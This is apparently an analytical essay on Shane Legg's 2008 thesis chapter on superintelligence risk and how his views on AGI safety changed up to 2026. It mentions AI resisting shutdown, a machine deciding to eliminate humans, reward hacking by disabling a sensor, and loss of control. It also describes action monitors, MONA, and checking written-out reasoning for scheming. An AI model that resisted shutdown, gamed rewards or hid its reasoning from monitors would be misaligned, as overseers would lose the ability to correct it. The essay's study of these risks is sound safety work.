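| A machine with any goal will resist being shut down | Nothing |

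The arguments missing from the chapter are important, but other people made them. Bostrom wrote about a paperclip machine in 2003, Yudkowsky about goals that might not survive self-modification, and Omohundro about machines that protect themselves. The summary's author seems to have described what a thesis on superintelligence written today would probably contain.

The author also leaves out an important part of Legg's case: even a small probability of superintelligent machines justifies preparing for them. A reader of the summary would think that Legg's warning depends on a very fast intelligence explosion and a machine that fights its owners. Someone who doubted either would reject the warning, although Legg's actual argument could hold without them.

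The summary also credits Legg with a mathematical version of Good's argument, in which intelligence grows faster than exponentially if each gain is bigger than the last. The risk section has no mathematics, and the claim about growth is false. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale and its first successor scores 110. If every gain is a tenth of the current score, growth is exactly exponential, and the score reaches 259 after ten generations. If every gain is the square root of the current score, each gain is still bigger than the last, but the score reaches only 222 and keeps falling further behind. Growth is faster than exponential only if the gains rise faster than the score itself. If every gain were the score squared, divided by 1,000, the score would reach 613 after ten generations.

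### Is the chapter evidence of where AI safety came from?

Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, a book chapter, discusses the thesis along with a "Superintelligence Canon" of writers that includes Good, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It introduces Legg as someone who defined intelligence, proposed a way to measure it and asked what superintelligence would be under that definition. This description fits the thesis well.

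The risk section doesn't support the online summary's stronger claim that Legg was among the first to state the problem of controlling AI "with formal clarity", because he doesn't state that problem there, formally or otherwise. According to the same summary, Legg's questions "directly shaped" DeepMind's research for over a decade. That may be true, but the thesis can't be evidence for it because it was written before DeepMind existed.

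Better evidence comes from people who worked with him. In a 2023 profile, TIME reports that Legg often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. So Legg spread his concern inside the company, though we can't tell from this how much it affected the research.

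The chapter could also interest critics who think AI companies got their fears from the Singularity Institute. It shows that Legg, who later co-founded a leading AI company, knew of the Institute's work in 2008 and recommended the Institute to other researchers. But it is weak evidence that he got his argument there, because he hardly uses the Institute's reasoning.

### Legg's answers in 2011

From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel sent questions about AI risk to researchers and published their answers, many of them on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel told the people he approached that he wanted to find out how academics saw the danger. Legg answered in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. His former co-advisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, also took part.

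Kruel asked Legg for the probability that "badly done AI" would lead to human extinction. Legg replied that people will probably die out eventually and that technology will likely play a part. He said this was very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For extinction that soon, he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

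This is a clear departure from the thesis, which discusses only the probability that the machines arrive. But the range can't safely be quoted as Legg's overall estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, because Kruel's question assumed that the AI was badly done, and Legg didn't say whether he had kept this assumption. If he had, and if half of all attempts are badly done, the overall risk from the first human-level AI would be between 2.5% and 25%. Even 2.5% would be enough to support the argument in the thesis.

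Legg thought prolonged suffering was unlikely. If a superintelligent machine "decided to get rid of us", he wrote, it would do so "pretty efficiently". The thesis doesn't make clear whether "power amplifies intention" refers to the builders' intention or the machine's, but in this remark the machine makes the decision. Legg still didn't explain why it would decide to get rid of us.

He was more specific about how a machine would become superintelligent. He expected the people who understood the first human-level machine to scale it up until it was significantly superhuman, and thought the machine would probably improve itself after that. This fills a gap in the risk section, which goes straight from a larger machine to Good's intelligence explosion. Scaling the machine up in steps would also give people a chance to test it between steps, if they were willing to slow down.

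Legg was less confident than before about what would happen next. He said self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even ideal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. The online summary attributes a similar caution about limits on intelligence to the thesis, but Legg expressed it in this interview, not in the risk section.

### A chicken and an egg

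Kruel also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". People didn't agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, so he didn't see how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions could usefully be addressed, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

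The answer is striking because Legg's thesis proposes a definition and a measure of intelligence. He was admitting that other researchers hadn't adopted them, not withdrawing them. But he sounds less hopeful about theory than in the risk section, where he encourages readers to explore whether the mathematics of AIXI can help with safety.

One LessWrong reader objected that understanding AGI isn't the same as trying to build it. The reader argued that researchers could study a range of designs, verify that the whole range is safe, and only then search it for one that works. This plan is reasonable if the safe range contains a working design. Otherwise, the careful researchers end up with nothing, and someone less careful may find a working design elsewhere.

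Legg's answer also shows a problem with the thesis's advice to start work at once. If he was right in 2011, much of the technical safety work has to wait for a design, although work on the moral and political questions doesn't. He doesn't separate these two kinds of work in the risk section.

Kruel asked whether people were spending enough on the problem. Legg said it needed much more money, but that simply adding money was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that the study of AI risk would remain "fringe" until people took the idea of AGI in their lifetimes seriously. The closing chapter of the thesis opens with the same complaint, that the subject is almost taboo.

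But by 2011 he had become more worried about what would happen when the taboo ended. In the thesis he had hoped that more well-known people would speak about the dangers. Now he said awareness might be a "double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers were concerned, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. A LessWrong user then asked Legg for another interview, partly to find out whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011. Legg replied that he and his colleagues weren't doing any media.

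### Safety without a proof

By 2025 Legg was chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind and led its AGI Safety Council. In April of that year Google (2025) announced *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and Legg spoke to the press about it. The paper sets out the company's approach, so it is better evidence of what he was willing to defend in public than of what he privately thought.

The approach includes methods that have no counterpart in the closing chapter, such as a monitor that checks an AI system's actions. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the monitor has to detect when it can't determine whether an action is safe, and should then reject the action or flag it for further review. This avoids the demand for a method that judges every program correctly, since the monitor can leave a case undecided. It isn't a guarantee, because the monitor may also make a wrong judgment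 with high confidence.

Another method, Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval (MONA), trains a system to optimize only its current step, while an overseer judges whether that step is good for the future. This gives the system no incentive to disable a sensor today to get false rewards later, unless the overseer approves of disabling it. But the system may never learn an excellent plan if the overseer can't see why its first step is a good one.

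These methods are for existing systems and don't require a proof. That fits Legg's position in 2011 that safety work needs a concrete design, and an online exchange in which he defended his aim of making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, "because that's likely to be the one that matters".

According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Legg said that there is no simple recipe for making AGI safe, but that something can be done. He called AGI "a very powerful technology" that "can and should be regulated". He had made the same point about its power in the chapter, but the call for regulation is new. In 2008 he asked researchers to think about the problem but didn't ask governments to do anything.

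Axios also reports that governments had become much less interested in the dangers of AI than the year before, because they wanted to beat other countries. In the thesis, Legg expects ethical thinking to be slow, but he doesn't consider that people might take a danger seriously and then lose interest.

### The DeepMind Institute

In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive. Its front page credits the opening essay to all three and includes the statement that "we urgently need interdisciplinary thinking" about what AGI will mean for humanity. Legg made essentially the same request in his thesis 18 years earlier.

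The essay is more specific than the chapter about what could go wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the essay names cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with "loss of control in future self-improving systems". In 2008 Legg wrote only of "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Loss of control is much closer to what Yudkowsky was describing at the time.

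Legg's concerns about society have also broadened. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he discusses economic disruption and the need for new social structures. In the thesis he mentions the wealth that machine intelligence could bring, but not the people who might lose their income because of it. One of the DeepMind Institute's first essays evaluates 11 policies for dealing with such disruption.

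Legg is now a Google executive, but his thesis is good evidence that he doesn't talk about dangerous AGI to make his company's products sound impressive. He wrote it before he had a company, for researchers who mostly thought the subject belonged in science fiction. His job may still affect which remedies he supports.

### Slower releases

Legg gave an interview to the Financial Times when the DeepMind Institute opened. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just proposed that AI companies slow the release of their most advanced models without pausing altogether. Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", according to Constantin.

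This goes beyond the chapter, in which Legg wants people to prepare for the machines but never suggests delaying them. His answer is still cautious. A Chinese report on the interview, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he thought people still needed to discuss seriously how to carry out such a plan.

According to 凤凰网科技, Legg also said in 2026 that the industry can't allow AI's capabilities to get ahead of safety. In the thesis he treats something similar as normal, since technology has usually advanced faster than people's thinking about its effects, and he concludes that people should start thinking about those effects early. Asking companies to prevent the gap is a much stronger demand, and meeting it requires some way of telling when safety has fallen behind.

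Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describe a possible warning sign in another of the DeepMind Institute's essays. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for scheming and deception. Shah and Dragan argue that GPT-6 Astra, a model from Google's competitor OpenAI, shows a worrying decline in how much of this reasoning people can follow. They think developers can keep building more capable models if they design the reasoning to stay readable, but that competition gives companies less reason to do so. They think regulation could help.
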